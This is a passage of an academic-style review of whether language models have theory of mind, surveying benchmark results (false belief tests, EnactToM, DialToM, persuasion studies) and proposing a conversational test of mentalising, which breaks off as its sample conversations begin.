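Here k is the number of people in the chain of beliefs, and sⱼ is the event that determines the answer to the part of the question that ends with the jth person. Suppose Ann and Tom both see the key go into the drawer, and Ann moves it to a jar after Tom has left. The question "Where does Ann think Tom thinks the key is?" has an effective order of two, because the move to the jar determines where Ann thinks the key is, while its earlier placement in the drawer determines where she thinks Tom thinks it is. If Tom had stayed to watch, and Ann had noticed him, the effective order would have been one.

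Many published tests require fewer levels of reasoning about beliefs than their labels indicate. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in the Hi-ToM benchmark require four different events, and in 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer is also the answer to a simpler question or the object's actual location. In the test that Street and colleagues used, no statement has an effective order above three, so GPT-4's result on it is weak evidence that the model can follow six levels of belief.

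The researchers then wrote 1,000 questions in which every level depends on a different event, and tested four models on them in September 2026. The stories involve deception and people who arrive late or are present but not paying attention. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models answered directly.

| Model | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order | 5th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
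| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

When the models could reason at length before answering, their average rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth order, so they can do better than the table shows. People got only about 9% right at the fourth and fifth orders combined, but they had to answer without rereading the story, so comparing them with the models is unfair. The first two columns matter more for ordinary conversation, which seldom goes beyond second order. Three of the four models got at least a quarter of the first-order questions wrong when they answered immediately.

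In two smaller open models, at least half of the wrong answers to fourth-order questions were correct answers to a shallower question, as if the models had stopped partway along the chain of beliefs. The four models in the table averaged 55.2% accuracy when they reasoned step by step in words. They averaged 76.6% when they only had to record who saw each event, and who knew that they had seen it, and an ordinary program worked out the answers from those records. Given perfect records, the program answered all 90 test questions correctly. So the models seem to have trouble both with recording who knows what and with following a long chain through the records.

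### Literal and functional theory of mind

In all of these tests the model answers questions about characters in a story, but a witness in a Turing test must also act on what it infers. In the ICML paper *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others correctly, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to them. They argue that most benchmarks measure only the literal kind, because researchers assume that anyone who can predict a partner will use the prediction. That assumption is safe for people but may be false for a language model.

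They define a measure of failure for each. Suppose that a partner makes T moves, a₁ to a_T, and the model predicts the moves â₁ to â_T. The literal loss is

L = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

The function φ turns the moves into whatever the tester wants to compare, which could be the moves themselves or the beliefs and intentions behind them. D measures how far apart the two results are. In the simplest case, φ leaves the moves unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

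The functional measure is regret, the reward that the model missed by not making the best possible reply to this particular partner:

Δ = (r₁* − r₁) + (r₂* − r₂) + … + (r_T* − r_T)

Here r₁ is what the model earned in the first round and r₁* is what the best reply would have earned.

Riemer and colleagues illustrate the difference with rock, paper, scissors. Suppose a partner plays Rock 100 times in a row, and a win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Someone who plays Paper every time scores 100 points. Someone who picks each move a third of the time wins, ties and loses about equally often, so they score about 0 and their regret is about 1 point a round.

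In the experiment, the partner repeated one move chosen at random. LLaMA-2 70B, a 2023 model, predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time when asked to. When it played, its regret was 0.971 points a round, so it earned about 3 points out of a possible 100. If it had always played the move that beat the one it predicted, its regret would have been 0.048 points a round, and it would have earned about 95 points.

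The model's play made some sense, because an even mix of the three moves is the standard game-theory solution, which no opponent can exploit. But it is a poor way to play someone who always plays Rock. Meta's chat-trained version of LLaMA-2 70B predicted slightly worse (92.1%) and played slightly better (a regret of 0.857 per round).

A simple program that counts past moves did better than all the language models, with 97.4% correct predictions and a regret of 0.083, yet nobody would credit it with theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define functional theory of mind by what an agent can do, whether or not it has any model of its partner's mind. Beating a partner who always plays Rock is therefore no evidence of mentalising, since an agent can do it just by predicting behaviour. Failure is still informative, because a model that doesn't use a prediction as simple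 as "Rock again" can't be relied on to use a subtle one about somebody's beliefs.

### Partners who adapt

LLaMA-2 is old, and later models play much better. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong et al., 2026) used opponents that adapt to the player. In its inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while a program playing the employer chooses whether to inspect. The program predicts how its own choices will affect the employee's expectations, so the employee has to anticipate that too.

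GPT-4.1 (April 2025) shirked in about 95% of rounds and earned an average of 0.371 per round, compared with 0.545 for people. When the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before each move, and used that prediction to select the move, its average rose to 0.556. GPT-5 (August 2025) averaged 0.533 without being asked for a prediction, and its score did not differ significantly from people's average.

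The prompt seems to have turned a literal ability into a functional one. But the same prompt also helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were worse than chance. Across the groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking earned more, so some of the gain may have come from no longer shirking in almost every round.

The researchers also had people and GPT-5 play a version of rock, paper, scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths about the player. As the programs became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly and GPT-5's rose, and GPT-5 earned more than people against every program. A fixed program is a limited substitute for a mind, and GPT-5 could have detected the pattern in its choices without attributing expectations to it. But GPT-5 also beat a program that reacts to what it expects the player to do next, which is much harder to do by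 counting past moves. The gap that Riemer and colleagues found is therefore not a permanent feature of language models.

### Telling a partner what they need to know

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on what their partners know and don't know, using 300 tasks in a simulated 3D house. In most tasks, two or three agents have to leave the house in a certain state, such as with a particular object in a particular cabinet. Each agent knows things that the others don't, can enter only some of the rooms, and can send only a few messages. At the end, the researchers ask each agent what another agent knows, which gives a literal score for the same task. They also ran every task with all private information shared and rejected any that the agents still failed, so that clumsy navigation wouldn't count as a failure of theory of mind.

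In May 2026, researchers reported results for seven models, including GPT-5.4, o3 and two Gemini models. On the hard tasks, the models correctly answered an average of 45.0% of the questions about their partners' knowledge. But no model solved any hard task in all three of its attempts, the researchers' main measure of success.

The models succeeded in between 3.3% and 8.3% of single attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task has a 1 in 8,000 chance (0.05³) of solving it three times in a row, so we should expect the score of zero unless a few of the tasks were reliably easy.

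A coding agent wrote the hard tasks after seeing example tasks, and current models had failed 90% of those examples. This made the tasks hard to carry out but didn't make the questions about knowledge harder, so a gap between task completion and question answering is partly a product of the design. On the standard tasks, for which the models had failed 80% of the examples, there was no gap on average. The seven models succeeded on about 19% of single attempts and answered about 19% of the questions correctly. Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of the standard tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly.

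The transcripts are better evidence of a real weakness. In a sample of 40 failures, the researchers attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. One agent knew the right cabinet but said so only after its partners had put the object in the wrong one. Another kept asking a partner to act in a room the partner couldn't enter. A person could make these mistakes too, but they are mistakes about what a partner needs and can do.

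### From a state of mind to the next remark

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of real conversations in which counsellors talk to clients, volunteers offer emotional support, or one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. In one task, a model reads part of a conversation and chooses the best of four descriptions of what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how much the speaker trusts the other person. In the other, the model gets the descriptions without the conversation and chooses which of four continuations came next. Guessing would score 25% on both.

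Most of the 14 models did well on the descriptions and very badly on the continuations. GPT-5 (2025) chose the right description 93% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of conversation, but the right continuation only 15% to 17% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 93% to 94% on descriptions and 6% to 13% on continuations. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 98% to 99% on descriptions and 80% to 87% on continuations.

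Yadav and colleagues treat the forecasting task as a test of functional theory of mind, but by Riemer's definition it tests literal theory of mind, because the model predicts what somebody else will say and doesn't adapt its own actions. Unlike most false belief tasks, it tests whether a model can predict what a person will do from several mental states at once.

Random guessing would score 25%, so where models scored far below that, something about the wrong options must have attracted them. GPT-4o had written those options to resemble the real continuation closely, and the researchers kept only 54% of the questions after human checks. When they replaced the wrong options with excerpts from unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored 95%, 92% and 62% on the three types of conversation. The models could recognise which continuation was on the right topic, but not which one fitted the speaker's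 state of mind.

The forecasting questions seem to have right answers. On a sample of 20, a professional counsellor got every question right, and a specialist in coding dialogue got 80%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. The sample is small, though, and ordinary participants did not attempt this task. On the easier task of choosing descriptions, they scored between 24% and 32%, which is close to guessing and suggests that many were not concentrating.

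The researchers also gave Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning to a weaker model, Mistral 24B, whose forecasting score on the counselling conversations rose from 6% to 60%. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. The researchers had removed direct references to the answer options, but the reasoning still went through the options and eliminated them, so Mistral may have mostly followed it to its conclusion.

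### Arranging what somebody will believe

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the false belief task, in which a model is asked what a character believes. They told a model which beliefs the characters should end up with, and let it move people and objects around a simulated building to produce those beliefs. Suppose Liam should wrongly believe Ava is in the break room. The model can send both there, then move Liam out, and then move Ava somewhere else. If it moves Ava first, Liam sees her leave and the plan fails.

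Each of the 600 tasks also had a matching version in which the model read a story and answered questions about it. The table gives results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. A model passed the questions for a task only if it answered all of them correctly. All four models date from 2025.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
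| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Three of the models were much better at answering than at acting, as Riemer and colleagues would predict. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, but it still acted successfully in 74 of the 102 tasks where it had answered a question wrongly. If it used one reliable record of who believed what to answer and to act, we would expect its failures to coincide more often.

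Forty people did the same acting tasks on a click-and-drag interface, after passing two simple trial tasks. Only GPT-5 did better than they did. Its success rate varied more than theirs across the five settings, which included a hospital and a hotel, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points compared with about 1 point for people. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on associations between words than people do.

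The characters in these tasks believe whatever they last witnessed, and they always go where the model sends them. A model could therefore succeed by following a rule about who was in the room, much as a chimpanzee might follow a rule about lines of sight. But the rule would have to cover what one character believes about another's beliefs, and the model would have to use it to plan several moves ahead. The characters' passivity probably explains much of the difference between GPT-5's 80% on these tasks and GPT-5.4's 3.3% on the hard household tasks. In the household tasks, the partners make their own decisions, have information the model lacks, and learn from the model only what it puts into a few messages.

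### Does training in theory of mind help users?

If a model uses theory of mind in conversation, improving its theory of mind should help the people who talk to it. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests four published methods on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Two are prompts that tell the model to take the other person's perspective or to reflect on what might happen next. The other two train the model further on theory of mind exercises, though the researchers could not apply one of these to GPT-4o. The methods improve both models' scores on existing theory of mind benchmarks.

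The methods made no reliable difference when the researchers simulated users who wanted help with maths, physics, moral questions, code or documents. On the exam-style questions, GPT-4o got 83.2% right without any of the methods and between 82.6% and 83.4% with them. In simulated counselling conversations, the prompts raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58, a small but statistically significant gain. Training sometimes did harm, as when one kind lowered Llama's rating for ethical conduct in emotional support conversations from 5.92 to 5.52.

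The researchers also asked 100 people to chat about a personal problem for three rounds and rank the replies from the different versions of a model. The rankings showed no significant preference for any version.

This has at least two possible explanations. The methods may teach models to do theory of mind tests without improving the ability the tests are meant to measure. Or the models may already have understood these users well enough that a real improvement had nothing to add. Gong and colleagues consider the second explanation for the small effect on users, and one of their examples fits it. When a user mentions having taken photos at an art gallery, the original model offers to help with any questions, while the modified models guess what the user might want to ask. These guesses take more account of the user's mind, but not everyone would find them more useful.

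### Does persuading somebody require a model of them?

Persuasion seems an obvious case of acting on what somebody believes, since its aim is to change those beliefs. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

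A persuader can succeed with arguments suited to one listener or with arguments that work on most people, such as those on a charity's poster. A language model has learned from an enormous number of appeals, debates and advertisements, and it can produce relevant facts faster than any canvasser. These advantages could explain a large average persuasive effect on their own. They require knowledge of people in general, but the model doesn't have to work out what a particular listener thinks.

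Researchers could test whether the model uses what it learns about a listener by showing the messages it wrote for one person to another person with different beliefs. If the messages persuaded both equally well, tailoring would have added nothing. If they persuaded only the intended person, the model must have picked up something about that person, though perhaps only their age or politics.

In the donation conversations in DialToM, GPT-5 was good at describing listeners but bad at forecasting them. A model like that could still raise a lot of money with strong general arguments. A persuader would give more convincing evidence of mentalising if it stopped making an argument once the listener had accepted it, or corrected a misunderstanding that the listener's replies revealed but never stated.

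## What would a conversation have to show to be evidence of mentalising?

A reply is evidence of mentalising if a witness that works out what people think would probably give it, and one that doesn't probably wouldn't. Few replies in small talk meet this standard, because either kind of witness might, for example, complain about the heating when the judge asks about its morning. To get evidence, the judge has to ask questions that the two kinds would answer differently.

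Seven patterns in a witness's replies would each count against a different rival explanation. One example can illustrate all seven patterns. A judge tells a witness that Marta has moved tonight's dinner from Luigi's to the Thai place. Tom is coming too, and may or may not know about the move.

### Only somebody's knowledge changes

In one game the judge adds "Marta's told Tom", and in another "Marta hasn't told Tom". The judge then asks in both games, "Tom's just texted 'see you at eight'. Do I need to reply?" A witness that keeps track of what Tom knows will say no in the first game and suggest telling him about the Thai place in the second.

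A witness that gives the usual answer to such a question, regardless of what each person knows, will get one of the two games wrong. Hu and colleagues show how a single story can hide such a mistake. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom after Anne has gone. A model may correctly answer "the kitchen" when asked where Anne will look, but only because forks are usually kept there. That guess would be wrong if Anne had watched Sally move the fork, because she would then look in the bedroom.

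*Doing Things with Words* (2025) uses several versions of one story in which the characters know different things, and reports that GPT-4 often chose actions that didn't fit what the characters believed. *CogToM* (2026) includes a task closer to conversation, in which the test-taker writes letters and has to describe the same thing differently depending on how much each reader knows about it.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill called this approach the method of difference: change one thing, hold the rest constant and see whether the result changes. According to Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, researchers who study apes use it when they change what another individual can see. They can't do this without also changing something visible, such as the position of a barrier. Similarly, the judge can't change what Tom knows without changing some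 of the words. The witness may have learned only that "hasn't told" goes with "tell him".

### Only the wording changes

The judge can test for that by describing Tom's ignorance in other ways. "Marta put it in the group chat, but Tom left that last week" and "Marta emailed everyone, and Tom's laptop is at the repair shop" should both get the same advice as "Marta hasn't told Tom". These sentences have almost nothing in common except that they imply Tom probably doesn't know, so a witness that relies on one phrase will fail on some of them.

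Halina thinks the main evidence that chimpanzees understand seeing comes from Mill's method of agreement. Chimpanzees treat others as unable to see food when the others face away, have their eyes closed or are behind an opaque barrier. No single experiment rules out a response to a visible cue, but she argues that no visible cue is common to all of them.

Details that have nothing to do with Tom's knowledge shouldn't affect the reply either. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested this with 160 negotiations between language models. Each negotiator had a private table showing how many points it would get for each outcome on five issues. A model then read the transcripts and identified which issue mattered most to one of the negotiators. The researchers rewrote that negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone but kept every offer the same. The model was right 52.5%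 of the time with the firm tone and 47.2% with the soft one, compared with 20% for guessing. Describing the negotiator as senior or junior made no difference.

A witness that passes both kinds of test may still have learned only which phrases go with knowing and not knowing. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) investigates how far such patterns in text can explain answers about beliefs. Steele and colleagues report that, among 41 open models, larger models were more sensitive to what a character implicitly knows, but the statistics of language did not fully explain people's sensitivity to it.

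### The witness keeps its own knowledge separate

The witness knows that dinner is at the Thai place. If Tom thinks it is at Luigi's and the judge asks "Where's Tom going to look for parking?", the witness should say near Luigi's. A witness that answers from its own knowledge will wrongly say near the Thai place.

*Doing Things with Words* notes that a language model usually receives the whole conversation as input, which gives it "omniscient knowledge". A correct statement about a character may therefore come from this access rather than from tracking what the character knows, so the judge has to ask about people who know less than the witness does.

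A witness can also project its own preferences onto others. Li and colleagues gave the reader of the negotiations its own points table. The reader identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched that negotiator's priorities, and 51.6% of the time when the table was inverted. Only the table differed, so the gain came from the reader's resemblance to the negotiator. A judge who shares a witness's tastes could likewise overrate how well the witness understands them.

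Li and colleagues also asked negotiators what their partners believed about them. The answers matched the partners' own reports 72.5% of the time, although those reports were right only 51.2% of the time. This could reflect an ability to track mistaken beliefs, but the same model answered for both partners, so it may have done well by predicting its own answers.

A witness that separates Tom's information from its own may still be treating Tom like an out-of-date record. Sahin and colleagues found that a model used largely the same components for false beliefs as for old photographs and copied lists.

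### Beliefs combine with aims

The judge can also bring in what Tom wants, since a photograph has no desires, by asking, "Tom's avoiding Marta tonight, and he hasn't heard about the move. Which of the two restaurants might he walk into?" Tom thinks Marta will be at Luigi's, so he will avoid it and might go to the Thai place. If he wanted to see her, the same false belief would lead him to Luigi's.

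This rules out both the rule that people go wherever they think an event is happening and a witness that always names the out-of-date location when somebody lacks information.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested combinations of this kind exhaustively. In their first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied what Jason believed about each container, which fruit he liked and what was really inside, giving 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 cases. Someone who weighs beliefs, desires and effort will walk to the basket only if he thinks the box contains nothing but fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a program that combined all three than with programs that left one out.

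The researchers then moved the problem to a film festival. Jason's character could see a film starting in 5 minutes or one starting in 90, and each was an action film, a romance or a mixture. Every case matched one in the fruit problem, so a witness with a general grasp of how beliefs and desires lead to actions should have made matching predictions. GPT-4o's two sets of predictions correlated at only 0.48. When it had to infer beliefs and desires from the action, the correlation between the two settings was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

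These tests date from November 2024, and newer models may do better. But the design still shows why a correct answer about Tom and Marta isn't enough evidence of mentalising. The judge should ask the same question about different people with a different aim, such as a colleague who wants to miss a meeting and has the old room number.

### The witness acts on the inference without a prompt

Suppose Tom doesn't know about the move, and the judge writes, "I'm going to text Tom 'running late, start without me'. Too blunt?" The judge has asked about tone, but a witness keeping track of what Tom knows might reply, "it's fine, but won't he be at Luigi's?"

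The rival explanation here is that the question "What does Tom think?" prompted the witness to consider Tom's beliefs, which it might not have done otherwise. People often attribute mental states spontaneously, and Hu and colleagues note that they do so even to shapes moving in a simple animation. Language models have often needed a cue to do so.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, identified a character's mental state correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time. There were two options, so the score was below the 50% expected by chance, which might happen if the model expected characters to act on facts that only the reader knows. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score to 63.2%. The model could identify the mental state when asked, but it often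 didn't use it to predict the character's action.

An unprompted warning about Luigi's might also come from a general habit of repeating important facts. The judge can check by sending the same message in the game where Marta has told Tom. A witness that gives the warning in both games is repeating it out of habit.

### The witness notices that it was wrong

Suppose the witness has said that Tom will go to Luigi's, and the judge later mentions, "He's just sent me a photo of the Thai place's menu and asked what I want." Tom evidently knows about the Thai place. The witness should infer this without being told and revise whatever depended on his not knowing, perhaps by saying "oh, he knows then, forget the text".

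Many chatbots apologise and reverse themselves as soon as a user objects. To rule this out, the judge should give the witness evidence of its mistake without saying that it made one. The judge should also try a remark that resembles evidence but isn't, such as "Tom had Thai food for lunch". If the witness then decides that Tom knows about the move, it is responding to the word "Thai".

The conclusions in the repair also have to be right. If Tom knows, he no longer needs a message, but he may still want to avoid Marta. Small models have difficulty tracking changes like these. On DynToM, a benchmark that follows characters' mental states across several scenes, Llama-3.1-8B got 19.7% of the questions right, where guessing among seven or eight options would score about 13%. Its score rose to 32.6% when it was shown solved examples.

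A witness that makes a successful repair may have inferred that Tom knows, or it may have reread the conversation and produced a fresh answer with no record of its earlier mistake. These two explanations are hard to tell apart in a text conversation.

### A new rule about who can know what

In Heyes's goggles test, the chimpanzee first learns something about its own view that it can then apply to somebody else. A judge can set up a similar test in conversation. Suppose the judge can send messages through two channels, blue and green, and one of them deletes all the numbers. The judge sends the witness a few messages through each without explaining the difference. The witness receives "bring bottles of wine at" through blue, and complete sentences through green. The judge then writes, "I sent Tom 'dinner's at 8' through blue. What does he know?" The correct answer is that Tom knows there is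 a dinner but not when it starts.

The judge decides at random which relay deletes numbers, so the witness can't have learned what "blue" means from anything it read before the conversation. Familiar associations, such as the one between receiving an email and knowing what it says, give the wrong answer. The witness has to learn a rule from its own side of the conversation and assume that the rule also applies to Tom.

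Unlike a chimpanzee, a language model may have read about the goggles experiment and recognise the type of problem. That would not help it guess the colour, though it might prompt it to look for a rule. More seriously, a witness could work out which characters reached Tom's phone without considering Tom at all. The judge should therefore also ask what Tom will do, for example whether he is likely to arrive on time if he is always early when he knows the time.

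### How much each reply is worth

None of these patterns is conclusive, so an observer has to combine them. A likelihood ratio shows how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. Call a witness that relies on wording and familiar patterns, without attributing mental states, a cue-follower. Then

likelihood ratio of a pass = (share of mentalisers who pass) / (share of cue-followers who pass)

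Suppose 90% of mentalisers and 60% of cue-followers pass an item. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which is weak evidence. Passing six such items, if they are independent, gives a ratio of 1.5⁶, or about 11. Passing a single item that 90% of mentalisers but only 10% of cue-followers pass gives a ratio of 9.

The observer multiplies the ratio by the odds they gave beforehand. If they thought there was a one in five chance that the witness mentalises, those odds were 1 to 4. The six weak items raise them to about 2.8 to 1, a probability of 74%. The single strong item would instead raise them to 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

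Failing a weak item is more informative than passing it. Only 10% of mentalisers fail it, compared with 40% of cue-followers, so a failure has a ratio of 0.25. A witness that passes five of the six weak items and fails one ends up with a ratio of about 1.9, because the failure cancels most of the evidence from the passes.

All these figures are made up, and researchers would have to measure the real ones. The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. If all six items contain the phrase "hasn't told", a cue-follower that has learned to respond to it will pass them all. In the extreme case, where any witness that passes one item passes the others, six passes are no stronger evidence than one, and the ratio is still 1.5. Items can also share a difficulty unrelated to mentalising. A witness that misunderstands the opening message and thinks Tom isn't invited may fail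 every question about him.

Heyes made a similar criticism of the evidence from apes. She imagined three animals, each of which distracts a rival and takes its food. One grooms the rival until it lies down, another presents itself sexually, and the third throws something and slips past when the rival gives chase. Each animal may simply have learned when one kind of rival is safe to rob, though an observer might see deception each time. More cases like these don't help if each has its own simpler explanation. She recommends combining tests, "each of which is fallible, but in a different way."

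A judge therefore learns more from one question about parking, one about Tom's wish to avoid Marta and one about the blue relay than from ten versions of "Marta hasn't told Tom". A witness with a shortcut for the parking question is unlikely to have one that also works for the other two.

### "It could still be following a complicated rule"

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still say that the witness has a more elaborate rule linking words to replies. Halina agrees that no single experiment on apes can rule out this kind of objection, because a sceptic can always explain the ape's behaviour by a rule about the visible cue instead of an inference about a mental state.

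Halina compares this to a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel raised about science in general. If a theory uses unobservable things to connect one observation to another, we can always state the connection without mentioning them. Hempel did not conclude that scientists should leave them out. Halina argues that if the objection worked against the claim that apes mentalise, it would work against any theory about unobservable things, so it is no special reason to doubt that animals mentalise.

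The sceptic may reply that the rule is simpler. *Snipping or Editing?* reports that the philosopher Elliott Sober argues this on the grounds that the rule leaves out one step, the chimpanzee's beliefs about its rival's mind.

That is true of a single case, but not necessarily of many. Suppose there are ten ways for Tom to miss the news and ten things that follow if he has missed it, such as going to the wrong street or needing a message. A witness would need 10 × 10 = 100 rules to link each way directly to each result, but only 10 + 10 = 20 if it first concludes that Tom doesn't know.

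The two structures should also lead to different behaviour when the judge teaches the witness one new consequence, for example that anyone who hasn't heard about the move gets a free dessert. A witness with the middle step should apply this at once in all ten situations, while a witness with a hundred separate links has to learn it separately for each one.

Sohail and colleagues tested rules against each other in another way, by fitting four explanations to the choices people made as employees in the inspection game. In the first, players repeated whatever had been rewarded, without representing the employer. In the second, they predicted the employer's choices from past ones. In the third, they also anticipated how their own choices would influence the employer. In the fourth, they chose between their options with fixed probabilities. The third explanation fitted people's choices best. A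 rule the researchers didn't consider might fit better, but a sceptic would have to specify it in enough detail to predict the next choice.

Halina complains that sceptics about apes rarely do this and tend to add a rule after each new result. The sceptics' objection is stronger when the witness is a language model, which may have learned many such rules from its training text. Judges should therefore rely most on questions, like the one about the blue relay, that rules learned in advance could not have covered.

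### Must the machine make human mistakes?

People make mistakes when mentalising. Hu and colleagues report that people also do worse on the altered false belief stories that researchers wrote to expose weaknesses in language models, though not as badly as the models did. Watt wanted a machine to reproduce such mistakes. A judge might therefore be suspicious of a witness that never loses track of who knows what.

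A machine doesn't need to make human-like mistakes to show that it mentalises, though such mistakes would matter to someone asking whether it reaches its answers as people do. Muchovej and colleagues ask only that a system's model of other people be coherent, general and consistent, whether or not it resembles ours. A consistent model can even be wrong. If a witness mistakenly decides that Tom hates Thai food, and so expects him to suggest another restaurant, eat beforehand and complain to Marta, it has still attributed a desire to him and used it to predict his actions. GPT-4o did poorly by this standard, because its predictions of actions often didn't fit its own inferences about the mental states behind them.

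Human-like mistakes are also weak evidence in a machine's favour, because the same mistake can have different causes. Psychologists have found that negotiators tend to assume a conflict even on issues where both sides want the same thing. The models that Li and colleagues tested seemed to share this bias, since they missed the best outcome on such an issue in 76.6% of their deals. But choosing at random among the deals acceptable to both sides would miss it about as often, so the models may have made no assumption about their partners.

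### People who would fail

A person with a theory of mind can still fail these tests. Someone who learned English recently may not know that "Marta's kept Tom in the dark" means that Marta hasn't told Tom something, and may give an answer about Tom that makes no sense. A tired or bored person may not bother to warn the judge about Luigi's.

Autism is a more contested case. In the 1985 study that made Sally and Anne famous, most of the autistic children gave the wrong answer, and many psychologists concluded that autistic people have an impaired theory of mind. In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued instead that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because their experiences of the world differ. He called this the "double empathy problem". If he is right, an autistic witness's reply that seems insensitive to a non-autistic judge may show that the two have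 misread each other, not that the witness can't mentalise.

This limits what we can infer from a failure. The likelihood ratios assumed that 90% of mentalisers pass an item. If an idiom means that only 60% of people who speak English as a second language pass it, and 60% of cue-followers also pass, the item gives no evidence about whether such a speaker mentalises, even if it works for other groups.

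The judge can reduce the problem by asking control questions. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what else a task requires and test for it separately. Before asking where Tom will park, the judge can ask where dinner was originally planned and whether Tom was in the group chat. A witness that gets these wrong has not followed the story, and its answer about Tom should count for little. For language models, it may help to state physical facts explicitly. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes research in which doing so removed many of the errors about the transparent bag. The judge should also let the witness ask what a question means and should ignore its style, since grammar and slang are irrelevant to who knows about the Thai place.

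These adjustments make the test fairer to machines as well, but failure is still informative. A witness that answers every control question correctly but keeps saying Tom will go to the Thai place, when he hasn't heard about it, probably isn't keeping track of what Tom knows.

### Who would be satisfied?

Suppose a witness shows all seven patterns reliably, on many subjects and with many judges. Philosophers would still disagree about whether that is enough.

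A follower of Ryle, for whom understanding Tom is a set of dispositions, would say yes, at least for conversation. It would be enough for the witness to show a pattern of adjusting to what Tom knows and wants, speaking up without a prompt and correcting itself. Handling the blue relay would be another disposition, but not an essential one, since many people who understand their friends have never had to cope with a strange rule.

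Other behaviourists reject the question, so they would not accept any list. In a commentary printed with Heyes's paper, the psychologist William Baum wrote that asking whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind is logically the same as asking whether it has a soul. He thought people learn to talk about what others know and want because their culture rewards it. On this view, a witness that passed every test would only show which cues lead observers to say that it knows or wants things.

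By Dennett's standard, a witness counts as mentalising if treating it as having beliefs about Tom's beliefs predicts its replies better than any simpler description does. The strongest evidence would be advice that changes with each combination of what Tom believes and what he wants, and that the witness offers when nobody has asked about Tom. An observer who ignored the witness's view of Tom would then keep getting its next reply wrong. The witness would also have to give the same advice when only the wording changed, since otherwise an observer could predict the advice from the wording. Dennett would not require the witness to make human mistakes.

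A functionalist would say that most of the list describes the role that a belief about Tom's belief should play. But the witness must also contain a state that plays this role, and Block's lookup machine could produce every one of the replies without one. So she would not count any set of replies as strictly sufficient. The replies are still strong evidence, and the blue relay adds the most, because a real machine is unlikely to have stored the answer when the judge makes up the rule at random.

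A functionalist who could examine the witness might start with the warning about Luigi's. If changing the witness's internal record of what Marta told Tom removes the unprompted warning but leaves the advice about tone the same, then the warning depended on that record. Someone who also requires human-like processing would still ask whether people keep track of what Tom has been told in the same way.

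## How could such a test be run and scored?

The following protocol is illustrative, and nobody has run it. It tests whether a witness responds when only its partner's knowledge changes, gives the same advice when only the wording changes, and acts on what it infers without being prompted.

A researcher plays Ines from a script, and the witness is either a language model or a person. They have ten minutes to plan a quiz night at a village hall by chat. Ines is in a shop with £40, and the witness has a list of what the hall already owns, so they have to talk to work out what she should buy. The team earns a bonus that shrinks by a penny for every word either of them types, which gives the witness a small reason not to repeat things Ines already knows.

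Early in the chat, Ines mentions that she has a new phone number and that her old one no longer works. After she and the witness agree on what to buy, Paul, the caretaker, sends a message that includes "Front door's jammed, use the side one." The message goes either to both of them or only to the witness, and its last sentence shows the witness who received it. Ines then writes, "Got everything, heading to the hall now." The witness must decide whether to tell her about the door.

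The table gives the last sentence of Paul's message in the four versions of the conversation.

| | Ines has the message | Ines doesn't have the message |
|---|---|---|
| Wording A | "Ines knows." | "Ines doesn't know." |
| Wording B | "Texted Ines on her new number too." | "Texted Ines on her old number too." |

The researchers pick a version at random for each conversation. In wording B, the two sentences differ by one word, and both say that Paul texted Ines. The witness has to remember what Ines said about her phone to work out that she missed the text to her old number.

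A real partner would make the chat more natural than a scripted partner would. But a partner who had read Paul's message might mention the side door, and the witness would know what the partner knew without having to infer it.

### Two sample conversations

Both of these use wording B. In each, Ines opens with "new phone btw, old number's dead. what's the hall got?" The witness replies, "tables, chairs, kettle. no cups or pens". Ines finds forty paper cups for £4 and a box of pens for £6, and the witness agrees to both. Then Paul's message arrives.

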